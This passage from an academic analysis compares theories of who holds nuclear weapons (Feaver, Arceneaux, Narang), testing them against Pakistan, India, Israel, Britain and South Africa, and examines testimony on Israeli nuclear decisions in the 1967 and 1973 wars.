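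Pakistan shows a different weakness in the hypothesis when it is applied to custody. Leaders who fear the army may want to keep nuclear weapons from it, but they also need the power to do so. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto behaved much as Feaver would expect. According to Arceneaux, when Bhutto began the weapons programme in 1972, he replaced the long-serving chairman of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Ishrat Usmani, with a close friend, Munir Ahmad Khan, and put the commission under strict political control. This worked until the army overthrew him. His daughter Benazir had at least as much reason to fear the generals but even less power to exclude them.

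Feaver's definition of stability partly defends his hypothesis against the Indian case. He defines a stable country as one whose army stays out of politics and largely runs its own affairs. India's army stays out of politics, but civilians have deliberately limited its autonomy. Arceneaux treats the absence of coups as perhaps the most important sign of stability, but if autonomy matters as much, India is not clearly stable. It is not clearly volatile either, because its leaders excluded officers from decisions without drawing them into politics. India then does not refute the hypothesis, but only because the hypothesis makes no firm prediction there.

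### An army's bargaining power

In 2015 Arceneaux concluded the opposite, that armies which intervene in politics obtain looser controls on nuclear weapons. Arceneaux drew this conclusion from India and Pakistan, but Britain is a counterexample. British forces stayed out of politics and still received complete weapons without coded locks.

Arceneaux later replaced stability with military autonomy. An army has high autonomy if it largely chooses its senior commanders, controls its own weapons, deployments and doctrine, and formally advises the government. He argues that armies generally want nuclear weapons in their own hands, because they can then train to fixed routines and depend less on politicians in a crisis. An autonomous army is likely to get that control, while civilians keep tight control if the army has little autonomy. In his full model, autonomy determines who controls the weapons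 only if the country faces neither a stronger neighbour nor serious threats to the regime at home.

Feaver and Arceneaux make opposite predictions for India because Feaver considers what politicians have to fear from the army, while Arceneaux considers what officers can obtain. In Feaver's account, Indian politicians could safely hand over the bomb because the army had never attempted a coup. Arceneaux argues that Indian officers could not obtain it, since they had little say even over conventional defence policy. The army's obedience supports both predictions, because it made the army safe to trust and also made its demands easy to refuse.

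The table shows what each claim predicts if it is taken alone.

| Country | The army | Feaver's stability hypothesis | Military-autonomy claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No coups, little autonomy | Delegation | Tight civilian control | Tight civilian control |
| Pakistan | Four coups, great autonomy | Tight control | Delegation | Army custody, with use capability handed over early in a crisis |
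| Britain | No coups, great autonomy | Delegation | Delegation | Delegation |
| Israel | No coups, great autonomy | Delegation | Delegation | Civilian custody, if Cohen is right |

The autonomy claim does better than Feaver's hypothesis, but both fail in Israel. Both imply that Israel's army should have received the weapons early, because it has long had wide freedom to run its own affairs and a large influence on security policy, and has never seized power. South Africa also fits the autonomy claim poorly. Its armed forces were politically powerful in the last years of apartheid, yet the president could not have a bomb assembled without two ministers.

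The autonomy claim may give the wrong reason even for India, where its prediction is correct. Admiral Prakash thinks politicians acted out of fear of the armed services, and Arceneaux reports that this fear grew after the 1962 defeat, partly because the army had taken over in neighbouring Pakistan. If so, Feaver was right that frightened leaders keep tight control of nuclear weapons, and the absence of coups was a poor measure of how frightened India's leaders were. The two explanations can also be combined, since fear led civilians to weaken the army and a weak army could not insist on having the bomb.

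Later changes in India slightly favour the explanation based on fear of a coup over the one based on the military's power. The armed services have had a larger part in nuclear work since the late 2000s without gaining much power over civilians. Politicians may have allowed this because they had become less worried about a coup. The evidence is weak, though, because politicians who were just as worried might also have allowed it if they needed trained crews for new missiles and submarines.

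### Who built the bomb

Israel's arrangement is better explained by how its programme began. Ben-Gurion left the army out of the project, and by the time the first devices were ready in 1967, a civilian agency had the scientists, the laboratories and the money.

The first choice of who holds the weapons can last for practical reasons. According to a working paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, a country with a new arsenal must at first manage it through the civil and military institutions it already has. Those institutions then acquire trained staff, secure buildings and secret budgets. Anyone who wants to move the weapons later has to take some of this away from them, and may not know enough to do it safely.

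India's history also supports the argument, since scientists ran its programme before a bomb became a serious possibility. Unlike regime type and trust, the argument also explains why India divided its weapons between two civilian bodies, each of which kept the parts it had made.

Britain chose military custody early, and that choice has also lasted. The armed forces kept the freedom that came with custody when Britain moved from bombers to submarines. They also kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed, although the collapse removed much of the danger of a sudden attack on Britain's arsenal. If Britain redesigned its nuclear command whenever its circumstances changed, it would probably have added locks by now.

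Pakistan counts against the argument. The founder of its nuclear programme was a civilian who relied on scientists, as leaders in India and Israel did, and he lost the programme to the army within about five years. Habits and budgets did not prevent this, because the scientists went on working under a different head of government.

Supporters of the argument can reply that founding choices last only while the founders' side stays in power. That "side" has to mean civilians in general, because civilian control survived changes of governing party in both Israel and India. In Israel, the party of Ben-Gurion's successors lost the 1977 election to its main rival. In India, the Congress party, which had started the nuclear programme, was in opposition when a government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party tested weapons in 1998 and set up the Nuclear Command Authority in 2003. In Pakistan, civilians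 lost control of the bomb when they lost power to soldiers.

The reply fits the facts, but it means founding choices explain less. If a choice survives only as long as the people who benefit from it stay in power, power explains the main outcome. Founding choices still explain which civilians have which parts, and why arrangements change slowly.

They also weaken over time even when civilians stay in charge. Israel replaced its founders' arrangements with the Minhal in 1966, later gave the army a share in nuclear work, and abolished the Minhal in about 2011. In Pakistan, the arrangement Zia made after the coup has lasted longer than Bhutto's, surviving Zia and several elected governments. Those governments never controlled the army, however, so we cannot tell from Pakistan whether habit alone would have kept the weapons where they were.

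### Cause or result

All three versions treat custody as a result of domestic politics. Born and colleagues likewise set out to assess how the relative influence of governments, armies and other groups shapes control of nuclear weapons in eight countries. But custody may also change an army's influence. If it does, the fact that a powerful army holds nuclear weapons does not by itself show whether the power or the weapons came first.

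Arceneaux quotes the political scientist Aqil Shah, who writes that controlling the state's most lethal means of force helps Pakistan's army advance its interests in politics. Nuclear weapons can do this without anyone threatening to use them. The SPD's work gives officers authority over laboratories and budgets, and a reason to keep information from civilians. According to Arceneaux, the army can also refuse political appointments within the SPD. These powers make it harder for a later government to take the weapons back.

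The same process can keep an army weak. If Indian politicians withheld custody out of fear, they also denied the services a source of power. A leader who fears a coup may also feel safer keeping the conventional army weak if he controls nuclear weapons that will deter foreign enemies. Researchers may then treat the army's weakness as a cause of civilian custody when it is partly a result.

Arceneaux tries to avoid this circularity by measuring an army's autonomy only in conventional affairs and in politics generally. This does not fully solve the problem, because an army with nuclear weapons may gain influence over conventional policy as well. Some of his evidence from India also concerns the nuclear command itself. He notes that the three services take turns leading the SFC, so none can dominate it, and that many of its commanders go on to other posts and must therefore avoid offending civilians.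 These facts describe how India controls its nuclear weapons, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

The dates are better evidence that, in both Pakistan and India, the political balance came first and shaped nuclear custody. Pakistan's army first seized power in 1958 and gave it up in 1971, just before Bhutto started the weapons programme, so custody cannot have caused that first period of military rule. Nor can it have caused the coup of 1977, because the army gained control of the programme through that coup. In India, civilians abolished the post of commander-in-chief soon after 1947, long before the country had a bomb.

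The dates do not show how much custody has since added to the power of Pakistan's army, which might dominate politics today even without the bomb. Israel's army has had great influence without holding the nuclear parts, so custody is not necessary for influence. India may provide a better test. If its armed forces get custody of complete warheads because new missiles require it, and then gain more say over appointments and budgets while politics otherwise stays much the same, custody will probably be part of the reason.

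## The view that outside threats decide

Scholars who stress outside threats think a country's enemies shape its nuclear arrangements more than its constitution does. For example, Pakistan's main cities and supply routes lie close to the Indian border. An elected prime minister with real power over the arsenal would face the same Indian army as the generals do, and would have much the same reason to want nuclear weapons that Pakistani troops could fire before the Indians overran them.

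The best evidence for this view comes from countries with very different governments. In their chapter for Narang and Sagan, Arceneaux and Feaver compare the nuclear-armed states other than the two Cold War superpowers and find that three have faced a severe threat from an enemy's conventional forces: France during the Cold War, Pakistan, and North Korea. France is a democracy, North Korea is a family dictatorship, and Pakistan has alternated between elected and military rule. Yet each either gave commanders, in peacetime, the ability to use nuclear weapons or seems to plan to do so early in a crisis. Outsiders know little about North Korea's arrangements, so the pattern covers two countries and probably a third.

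### How strategy sets the moment

Narang explains how a foreign threat affects who can fire nuclear weapons and when. Every government eventually has to hand over the ability to use them, and he argues that the timing depends on its nuclear strategy, meaning what it wants the weapons to achieve.

A government that fears invasion may threaten to use nuclear weapons first, against the invading army. Narang calls this asymmetric escalation. The threat is credible only if troops near the front can still fire the weapons after the enemy has cut their links to the capital, so the government has to give them that ability early in a crisis. A government that does not fear being overrun can instead promise to strike back after a nuclear attack, a strategy called assured retaliation. It can wait until late in a war to give troops the ability to fire, perhaps until it gives the order, provided its communications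 survive.

In Narang's other strategy, which he calls catalytic, a government that is losing a war reveals or tests a nuclear weapon to alarm a powerful ally into helping. It would do so in the middle of the war, because at the start it may still hope to win alone, and near the end help might arrive too late. South Africa planned to show one of its bombs to Western representatives and, if that failed, to test one. Narang also classes Israel in the 1970s as catalytic. A government with this strategy may never give its armed forces the ability to fire nuclear weapons, since a few support staff can prepare a demonstration.

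Pakistan is Narang's main example of early handover. It can lock its weapons away in peacetime because the risk of an unprovoked Indian attack is "essentially zero". Once the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably fit warheads to its short-range Nasr missiles and move them towards the front. If the missile units then lost contact with their superiors, each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened Pakistan's existence. Narang writes that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one. He thinks Pakistan may accept this danger deliberately, so that its troops can use the missiles before Indian forces overrun them or cut their communications. He adds that the danger may help to deter an invasion.

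Narang also considers a government's relations with its own military. He thinks China waits so long to hand over use capability partly because no enemy could easily overrun it, and perhaps also because the Communist Party wants to control its army. The United States and Britain gave submarine crews use capability in peacetime because they trusted their crews and procedures. An outside threat may therefore determine how long a government can safely wait before handing over use capability, while trust in its officers may determine how much sooner it is willing to do so.

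### Arceneaux's decision tree

When outside threats favour one kind of control and domestic politics favours another, a theory needs a rule for which one prevails. Arceneaux's rule is a decision tree with three questions in a fixed order.

He asks first whether the country has a nearby enemy with decisively stronger conventional forces. The enemy must also be able to reach the country, so mountains or a wide stretch of water can change the answer. A government that cannot stop an invasion with conventional forces has a reason to make even a small invasion likely to end in nuclear war. To do that, it has to let commanders fire early, which rules out assertive control.

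He then asks whether anyone at home threatens the regime's survival, through a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protests. Leaders who face such a threat want to keep nuclear weapons under close control. This lets them deny their rivals a source of power, use the bomb's prestige for themselves, and protect the weapons from people trying to overthrow them. If the country also has a stronger enemy next door, Arceneaux expects conditional control as a compromise.

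He asks how much autonomy the armed forces have only if the answer to both questions is no. The table shows his prediction for each branch and the countries as he classified them in his dissertation.

| Nearby, stronger enemy? | Threat to the regime at home? | Military autonomy | Predicted control | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Makes no difference | Delegative | France, 1960–91 |
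| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Makes no difference | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No | High | Delegative | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
| No | No | Low | Assertive | India, China |

The order of the questions lets Arceneaux explain South Africa, where the armed forces had great influence but did not control the bomb. Because the apartheid government feared for its survival, Arceneaux's prediction does not depend on the armed forces' autonomy. In the 1980s, the armed forces asked for long-range missiles and for fourteen warheads of the existing type instead of the planned seven. President P. W. Botha refused because of the cost and because he wanted the bomb only as a deterrent.

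But the army did not threaten the apartheid government, and Botha trusted and depended on it. A 1988 foreign ministry paper gives a better reason for keeping the bomb from soldiers: if South Africa used it, the international response would destroy the government the bomb was meant to protect. This reason concerns the bomb's purpose more than any fear of rivals, so it supports Narang's argument at least as well as Arceneaux's.

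### Pakistan: yes to both questions

Pakistan faces a stronger enemy than India does. In the two decades after the 1998 tests, India spent an average of more than $44.1 billion a year on its armed forces, in 2017 dollars, and Pakistan just over $7.9 billion. Feroz Khan, the retired Pakistani brigadier, told Arceneaux in 2019 that India would break through decisively within one or two weeks of fighting. Some analysts think the two armies are more evenly matched, at least near the disputed line in Kashmir. Arceneaux replies that India could break through elsewhere along the border, and that the gap in spending will worsen Pakistan's position.

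Pakistani officials have linked this weakness to their nuclear plans. In 2009 a foreign ministry spokesman, Abdul Basit, warned that India's purchases of advanced weapons would "lower the nuclear threshold". India had meanwhile developed plans, commonly called Cold Start, to seize a limited amount of territory quickly after a terrorist attack and use it to bargain. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the SPD from 2000 to 2013, said in 2015 that Pakistan built the Nasr because some Indians thought there was still room for such a conventional war.

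Arceneaux cites Pakistan's four coups, terrorism, religious extremism and the A. Q. Khan affair as evidence of the threat at home. His model therefore predicts conditional control, and Pakistan's physical arrangements fit that prediction. Analysts estimate that Pakistan keeps the parts of its weapons no more than ten kilometres apart in peacetime, and perhaps at a single site. Soldiers could assemble the weapons quickly, but a thief would have to find and take more than one part.

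The codes also seem to be within the army's reach. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general who later became national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that military bases hold the codes and that junior officers can assemble them on their unit commanders' orders. This differs from Feroz Khan's later account, in which the SPD releases the codes after the National Command Authority gives the order. Both may be right if Pakistan has different rules for peace and war, or has changed its rules. Khan himself wrote in 2003 that the custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch even if no orders reach them.

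### India: no to both questions

Arceneaux classifies India as safe only in the sense that neither of the nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, Pakistan and China, could overrun it with conventional forces. India has fought wars with both, but Pakistan is weaker on land, at sea and in the air, and the Himalayas leave a Chinese army few ways in.

His interviews support this. Admiral Prakash, Major General Dipankar Banerjee and Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser, all described the conventional threat from China as modest. Bharat Karnad, who sat on the board that drafted the 1999 doctrine, told him that Pakistan, being weak, had limited influence on India's first decisions about nuclear control. Manoj Joshi, another former member of the board, said India could still keep control centralised because it faced no conventional threat to its existence.

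Gupta and Banerjee said Indian policymakers did not regard delegating nuclear authority as a workable response to attacks by militants whom Pakistan supported. India instead developed Cold Start, which relies on tanks and aircraft. Because India had the stronger army, it did not need nuclear weapons to respond.

India has had caste conflicts and nationalist movements, but Arceneaux finds that none has threatened the political order. The remaining factor is the autonomy of the armed forces, which is low, so he predicts assertive control. The prediction is correct, but it does little to support the view that outside threats decide who holds the weapons. India's safety from invasion allowed its politicians to keep soldiers away from the bomb, but domestic politics explains why they wanted to. Arceneaux and Feaver likewise conclude that outside threats do not seem to have shaped India's system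 much.

Most of these interviews took place in early 2019. The next year, a clash with Chinese troops killed at least twenty Indian soldiers. One clash does not give China a route across the mountains. But if an Indian government came to believe that China could invade successfully, the tree would predict delegative control, because India's regime is secure at home. Soldiers would then hold complete weapons in peacetime. It is hard to imagine an Indian government going from one extreme to the other without passing through the conditional system that Pakistan uses. Narang's sliding scale handles gradual change better, and he already calls India's timing ambiguous.

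### Israel: the case that does not fit

Israel had its first nuclear devices in 1967, when it was surrounded by hostile states. The Six-Day War then showed that its army was stronger than theirs, so Arceneaux classifies Israel as safe from conventional defeat since 1967. The 1973 war was costly, but Israel won it, and the 1978 Camp David Accords led to peace with Egypt, its strongest neighbour. He also classifies the regime as stable and the armed forces as highly autonomous. The tree therefore predicts delegative control, but the limited evidence, mostly from Cohen, suggests assertive control.

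Israelis had good reason in 1973 to fear that Egypt and Syria might defeat them, so the two countries could count as a stronger enemy in the years up to that war. That reading does not help the view, which would still predict delegative control if Israel's regime was secure at home.

The huge protests of 2023 are poor evidence that Arceneaux's model explains Israel today. Arceneaux counts mass protests as a threat to a regime, and the model predicts that a threatened regime with no stronger neighbour will choose assertive control, which Israel seems to have. But the protesters were defending the courts against a government's plans, not trying to overthrow the political system, and civilian custody was already more than fifty years old. Arceneaux also cannot use the fact that civilians kept the bomb from the army as evidence that the army is weak, because civilian custody is the outcome the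 model has to explain.

Arceneaux and Feaver offer a different explanation in their chapter for Narang and Sagan. They write that Israel's "sufficiently benign" surroundings and its strategy of retaliation now permit assertive control, and that domestic politics explains Israel poorly. But Britain was also safe enough for assertive control and did not choose it. In Arceneaux's own decision tree, safety from invasion only leads to further questions, and the answers for Israel produce the wrong result.

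By Cohen's account, Israeli leaders decided to keep the pits apart from the aircraft and missiles because of a promise to the United States. This outside influence does not appear in the tree, because Arceneaux's model includes only enemies and the United States was Israel's friend and arms supplier. Narang's catalytic strategy comes closer to accounting for the promise, since that strategy depends on what a government wants from a powerful ally.

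### Two explanations Arceneaux rejects

The arsenal-vulnerability hypothesis also concerns threats from abroad, but the danger is a nuclear strike rather than an invasion. A country with few warheads, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy could lose its whole arsenal in one attack, so the hypothesis predicts that it will let commanders fire early.

Arceneaux rejects this view mainly because India has kept tight control despite having two neighbours that could strike its forces quickly. China also kept tight control, though it long had reason to fear Soviet and American attacks. Pakistan is early to give its military the ability to use the weapons, but he argues that it designed its system to stop an Indian invasion, not to save its warheads from a nuclear strike. In Britain, the air force already had its freedom to act before politicians began to worry about a Soviet strike on the bombers.

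India and China are strong evidence against the hypothesis. Pakistan is weaker evidence, because the two dangers overlap. Arceneaux himself says an invading army can cut communications, and Narang expects Pakistan to hand over use capability early partly because India might attack its command network. An officer who can fire without orders is useful in either case. Arceneaux also relies on public statements by Basit and Kidwai. Both were warning India against a conventional attack, and officials are unlikely to announce that an enemy could destroy their country's arsenal.

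Arceneaux also criticises the strategic-rationale hypothesis, a simpler form of Narang's argument. It predicts that countries that plan to use nuclear weapons first will delegate control, while countries that plan only to retaliate will keep it. Arceneaux objects that India and Britain both plan to retaliate yet have opposite systems, and that Pakistan plans for first use but centralises control in peacetime.

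The comparison of India and Britain is a serious objection, and Narang can answer it only by adding Britain's confidence in its crews to his account. The objection about Pakistan counts against a theory in which a country either delegates or does not, but not against Narang's argument about timing, because he expects Pakistan to keep its weapons locked up until a crisis makes an attack likely.

In his dissertation, Arceneaux is more favorable to the strategic-rationale hypothesis, calling it the most compelling alternative to his own theory. He thinks the two are probably complementary, because the conditions that shape control also shape strategy. The most plausible combination is that a strong enemy leads a government to plan for first use, which then requires an early handover. Both of the explanations he rejects fit Israel better than his tree does, since Israel has no nuclear-armed enemy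 nearby and, according to him and Feaver, plans to retaliate.

### Nine cases in ten

In the paper that sets out the tree, Arceneaux reports that it correctly predicts nine of ten cases, or eight of nine if North Korea is left out for lack of data. In his 2019 dissertation, he reported seven of eight without North Korea and identified Israel as the one failure. Israel is almost certainly the failure in the paper's count too.

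Someone who guessed at random among three types of control would get nine or more right out of ten only about once in 2,800 attempts. This comparison is of limited use because Arceneaux already knew how these countries controlled their weapons when he built the model. He also decided how to classify each country's enemies, politics and army.

The table above has nine entries on five branches. If someone chose the prediction for each branch after looking at the results, at least one entry on every branch would be sure to fit, which guarantees five correct answers out of nine. Only four entries are left to test the model. Arceneaux himself sets North Korea aside. France since 1991 is uncertain because specialists disagree about whether French submarine crews can now fire without a code from political leaders. Israel does not fit. The only clear success is that India and China, which share a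 branch, have the same type of control.

This way of counting is harsh on Arceneaux, who gives reasons for each prediction and did not simply copy the results. But his ten cases amount to fewer than ten independent tests. They come from only eight countries, and France is counted both before and after 1991, even though countries tend to keep their habits.

A single judgement can also change the score noticeably. China fits because Arceneaux decides that the Soviet Union was not decisively stronger along their border. He points out that China often had twice as many troops in the region and that Soviet supply lines were poor. If he had decided otherwise, the tree would have predicted delegative or conditional control for China during its conflict with the Soviet Union, and either prediction would have been wrong.

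Ten cases can therefore show that the three factors are worth studying, but not that Arceneaux has put them in the right order. He concedes that further research must establish whether the matches arise for his reasons or are incidental. His interviews and documents are better evidence than the score, because they show what worried officials. They support him well on Pakistan, and they also support him on India, though mostly by showing that politicians there did not fear invasion.

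### Timing and custody are different questions

Narang and Arceneaux explain when soldiers gain the ability to fire a nuclear weapon, but not which institution has custody of it before then. Pakistan could give soldiers that ability early even if a civilian agency guarded the warheads, provided the vaults were close to the missile bases and the staff had practised the transfer.

Pakistan's history shows that why a country wants a bomb and who controls it are separate questions. India was the stronger neighbour both before and after July 1977, when the programme passed from a civilian prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to a general, so the threat from India cannot explain the change in control. The defeat of 1971 explains why Pakistan wanted a bomb, but Bhutto responded to that defeat by giving the work to civilians.

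Israel's experience also suggests that outside threats don't decide who holds the weapons. Its security improved greatly between the eve of the Six-Day War and the peace with Egypt, but according to Cohen, the Minhal had custody of the nuclear parts throughout.

Threats may still influence custody indirectly. Moving a weapon from one organisation to another takes time, so a government that expects to need its weapons early in a war has a reason to let the armed forces guard them. This reason probably helps Pakistan's army defend its control of the weapons today, but it cannot explain how the army gained that control, because the army took over the programme before Pakistan had any weapons.

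In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) writes that assertive control typically results from distrust of the military and from an unwillingness to involve powerful military organisations in nuclear decisions. This account is close to Feaver's view and more political than the one in Arceneaux's tree. It also fits poorly with the tree, in which a powerful army in a safe and stable country gets delegative control.

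Arceneaux's theory concerns threats to the survival of "the regime", a term that is also ambiguous in Pakistan's case. If it means the elected government, the army is the main threat to it. His theory then implies, as Feaver's does, that prime ministers should have kept the weapons away from the generals, but they lacked the power to do so.

If the regime is the army, the threats come from militants and from politicians who might try to take the programme back. This reading fits his evidence better. He describes Musharraf's ordinance of 2007, for example, as a way to stop domestic rivals from weakening the army's oversight of the weapons. But then the coups, which he offers as evidence of danger to the regime, are how the regime came to power.

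On either reading, the answer to his question about threats at home is yes, so the tree still predicts conditional control. But the constitutional amendment of November 2025 made it very hard for any government to remove Field Marshal Munir. If his hold on power became so firm that nobody at home could threaten it, and India remained stronger, the tree would instead predict that Pakistan would give its field commanders complete weapons in peacetime. Even then, militants would be a strong reason to keep the weapons locked away.

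## What happened to custody in crises

If domestic politics decides who holds nuclear weapons, custody arrangements made in peacetime should stay the same during a war, because the people who made them are still in charge. If outside threats decide, the arrangements should change as the danger grows. The crises involving Israel in 1967 and 1973 and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 provide some evidence. No one used nuclear weapons in any of them, and most of what the public knows about them comes from a few witnesses, some of whom contradict one another.

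### Israel, 1967: a colonel's plan

In late May 1967, as Egypt massed troops in Sinai, Israeli scientists hurriedly put together the country's first nuclear devices. Munya Mardor, who ran the weapons developer RAFAEL, wrote in his diary for 28 May that he had watched teams assemble and test a "weapon system" and bring it to operational alert. He published the entry in 1981 without saying what the system was. Cohen later learned from an anonymous source that there were two devices, or possibly three.

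Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov, who was in charge of weapons development on the general staff, planned how to use a nuclear weapon, and he described the plan in *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 1999). Ya'akov was visiting the RAND Corporation in California when he received a message to return home. His superior, General Rehavam Ze'evi, told him to prepare everything he had. Ya'akov wrote an operation order, Ze'evi edited it, and they took it to the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, who had recently collapsed under the strain of the crisis. Rabin was sitting alone, and Ya'akov was not sure Rabin was taking in what they told him, but Rabin signed the order. Ya'akov thought the process had taken about half a day.

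The plan was called Shimshon, the Hebrew form of Samson. Two helicopters would carry a small team, including at most a platoon of commandos, to a mountain near Abu Ageila in eastern Sinai, while paratroopers staged a diversion. The team would spend the night assembling the device, then wait about a kilometre and a half away for the order to set it off. Ya'akov wanted the whole world to notice the explosion, so that the great powers would intervene or Egypt would stop. The aim was not to kill many Egyptians. He and Ze'evi thought the device might be used if Egypt advanced as far as Ashdod, on Israel's coast, or attacked with missiles, but they left the decision to the prime minister, Levi Eshkol.

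Civilians probably kept custody of the nuclear parts throughout. Ya'akov remembered that the device was in one place and its core in another, and that a helicopter would collect both only after an alert order. Nobody had rehearsed the operation, and the order never came. Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the war, 5 June, while Ya'akov waited in his office in Tel Aviv.

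Israel Dostrovsky, the head of the Minhal, knew of the plan, because he joined Ya'akov on a helicopter flight to look at the site. It is much less clear whether Eshkol knew. Ya'akov said that the order to detonate would have had to come from both the prime minister and the chief of staff. But the preparations needed help from the Minhal and RAFAEL, which Rabin did not command. When Cohen asked how Rabin could give them orders, Ya'akov replied, "Good question." He supposed that Dostrovsky had telephoned the prime minister's office and that Eshkol had told him to cooperate, but admitted he did not know this. He added that in those days the civilians might have cooperated with the army without hesitation.

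Other testimony suggests that Eshkol opposed the idea. In *Interview with Tzvi Tzur by Boaz Lev Tov*, Lev Tov (2001) summarised accounts by Shimon Peres and the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, according to which somebody proposed a nuclear demonstration early in the crisis and Eshkol turned it down. If so, Rabin may have signed an order to prepare a demonstration that the prime minister had already rejected, perhaps without knowing of Eshkol's decision.

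Tzur, whom Moshe Dayan put in charge of the project at the beginning of June, called talk of a demonstration "nonsense altogether". He said he had merely asked Ya'akov and the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether a demonstration was technically possible, and that he had done so after the war began. Ya'akov remembered meeting Tzur about it almost every day before the war.

Ya'akov's account is more believable on the main point. By Cohen's estimate, Rabin signed the order around 24 or 25 May, about a week before Tzur arrived, so Tzur may not have known how the plan began. Tzur also had a reason to play the plan down. When Tzur spoke to Lev Tov, Ya'akov was under arrest for talking about these events, and Tzur thought publishing the story would harm Israel. But Tzur did confirm that officials looked into a demonstration, and he said Israel afterwards spent a lot of money to make one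 possible. No document can settle the matter. Ya'akov kept a copy of the order in a safe at home until security officials learned of it, and he no longer had it when he spoke to Cohen.

Cohen regards Shimshon as closer to an improvised exercise than to a plan Israel could have carried out. But three officers took it as far as the chief of staff's signature, and nobody has shown that an elected leader approved it. To complete it, they would have had to get the core from civilians. Israel won too quickly for anyone to find out whether those civilians would have waited for Eshkol's approval.

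### Israel, 1973: Dayan's request

After hearing the scientists' work explained in 1967, Dayan reportedly said that it was not for now, but "maybe for the next round". The next round began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked while Dayan was still minister of defence. By the following afternoon he had visited both fronts and was talking about the destruction of Israel.

The main source for what he did next is Arnan Azaryahu, the aide to the minister Israel Galili, who told the story on video in *Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 2008). Azaryahu was sitting in the corridor outside Prime Minister Golda Meir's office, waiting to go to lunch with Galili. Shalheveth Freier, Dostrovsky's successor, walked up, noticed him and sat down several benches away without a greeting. This puzzled Azaryahu, because the two men were good friends.

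Galili explained over the meal that the ministers had been about to leave when Dayan said he had forgotten something important. With the Syrians advancing and little time left, he wanted Israel to also prepare its nuclear option for a demonstration. He had asked Freier to wait outside. He argued that if Meir authorised the preparations now, Israel could act within minutes of a later decision instead of losing half a day. Galili and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, objected strongly. They said reserve units were on their way to the Golan Heights and would soon change the balance, and that nobody should panic. Meir told Dayan to forget it. He accepted her decision, though he was plainly unconvinced.

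Galili then left the office, saw Freier still on his bench and went back in. He was afraid that Dayan might not pass on the refusal, so he asked Meir's military secretary to call Freier in and have Meir tell him herself.

Civilian custody let Meir enforce her decision by speaking to one man, because Freier's staff kept the nuclear parts and Freier answered to her as prime minister. Keeping the parts separate also gave the ministers time. *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013) estimates that Israel had ten to twenty weapons, mostly bombs for Mirage jets, and that assembling and arming them could easily have taken more than half a day. Dayan wanted to shorten that delay, but his colleagues refused because they did not want to come any closer to using the weapons.

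The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, had no part in the decision. Dayan waited until Elazar had left the room, and Azaryahu thought this was because Elazar might have objected. Cohen adds another explanation, that the weapons were not military assets and so were none of Elazar's business. Eli Zeira, who headed military intelligence in 1973, recalled that Dayan told the top commanders more than once not even to think about nuclear matters.

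Azaryahu's evidence is second-hand, and he gave this interview at 91, some 35 years after the war. The official minutes contradict him on some details. For example, he thought the ministers had discussed sending the former chief of staff Haim Bar-Lev to the northern front at this meeting, but they discussed it at another one. Azaryahu could not date the meeting. Cohen worked out that it was on 7 October, although he had earlier placed it on the 9th. The minutes neither confirm nor refute the central claim, because they stop at 4.20 pm, when the formal meeting ended and only Meir and her three senior ministers stayed behind.

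*The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* (Raz, 2014) offers two further pieces of evidence. Azaryahu had already said in a 1995 interview that Dayan suggested "threats or a test explosion or the like". In testimony published in 2013, Bar-Lev wrote that Meir had told him that Sunday about Dayan's despair. According to Bar-Lev, Dayan wanted to retreat on both fronts and, if that failed, to use "non-conventional means". Bar-Lev's account supports the story that Dayan raised the subject on 7 October, but it does not confirm that he asked for a demonstration. What Bar-Lev describes sounds more like actual use.

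Seymour Hersh wrote that on 8 October the ministers decided to arm the weapons and used the threat to extract an airlift of supplies from the United States. Freier and Ne'eman both denied this. Cohen notes that the minutes for 8 October do not mention nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence because he believes the ministers deliberately kept the discussion of 7 October out of the minutes. The denials and the lack of any trace of such a threat in American records are stronger evidence.

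### Had someone already acted?

Meir's refusal would mean less if Dayan had already begun preparing nuclear weapons. *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) concludes that Israel probably readied some of its nuclear forces in the first days of the war, as a precaution and not as a signal. The study, done for the American research centre CNA, took almost a year and drew on open and classified American archives and interviews with officials.

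This conclusion depends heavily on William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the White House's National Security Council staff. He remembered an intelligence report from between 7 and 9 October that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He assumed the missiles were nuclear because they were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary explosives. Colby and colleagues could not find the report. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defence, did not remember it, though he considered Quandt highly reliable. Henry Kissinger and his deputy denied there had been any alert. In Israel, Peres said there was at most an "operational check" of the missiles and that the cabinet never approved an alert.

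Colby and colleagues suspect that Dayan gave the order, possibly through Tzur, but write that who authorised the steps "remains a mystery". They say Meir may also have approved the steps, or officials below Dayan may have thought them too technical to need approval. They summarise Azaryahu's testimony as saying that, as he understood it, Dayan had already told Freier to take some first steps, but in the transcript Azaryahu says it was not clear whether Dayan had.

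There is also a claim that civilians released some of the weapons. Cohen wrote in 2019 that there was evidence that "nuclear assets" were transferred to air bases, but he gave no source. In 2013, he had listed stories of bomb parts rushed to air bases among the anonymous tales that made up the war's "mythology". He may have learned something in between, but unless he explains what, his 2019 statement is a poor basis for saying that the separation broke down.

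Raz thinks nothing happened in the first days and that Quandt confused two events. On 17 October an American satellite found two brigades of Soviet Scud missiles in the Nile Delta, and the Israelis feared they had nuclear warheads. Elazar ordered a Jericho battery into the open without camouflage. Ne'eman later explained that the Israelis wanted Soviet satellites to see it and that the Egyptians would have to guess what warheads it carried. He also said this was the first time Israel had deployed the missiles. Colby and colleagues treat this deployment as a separate incident.

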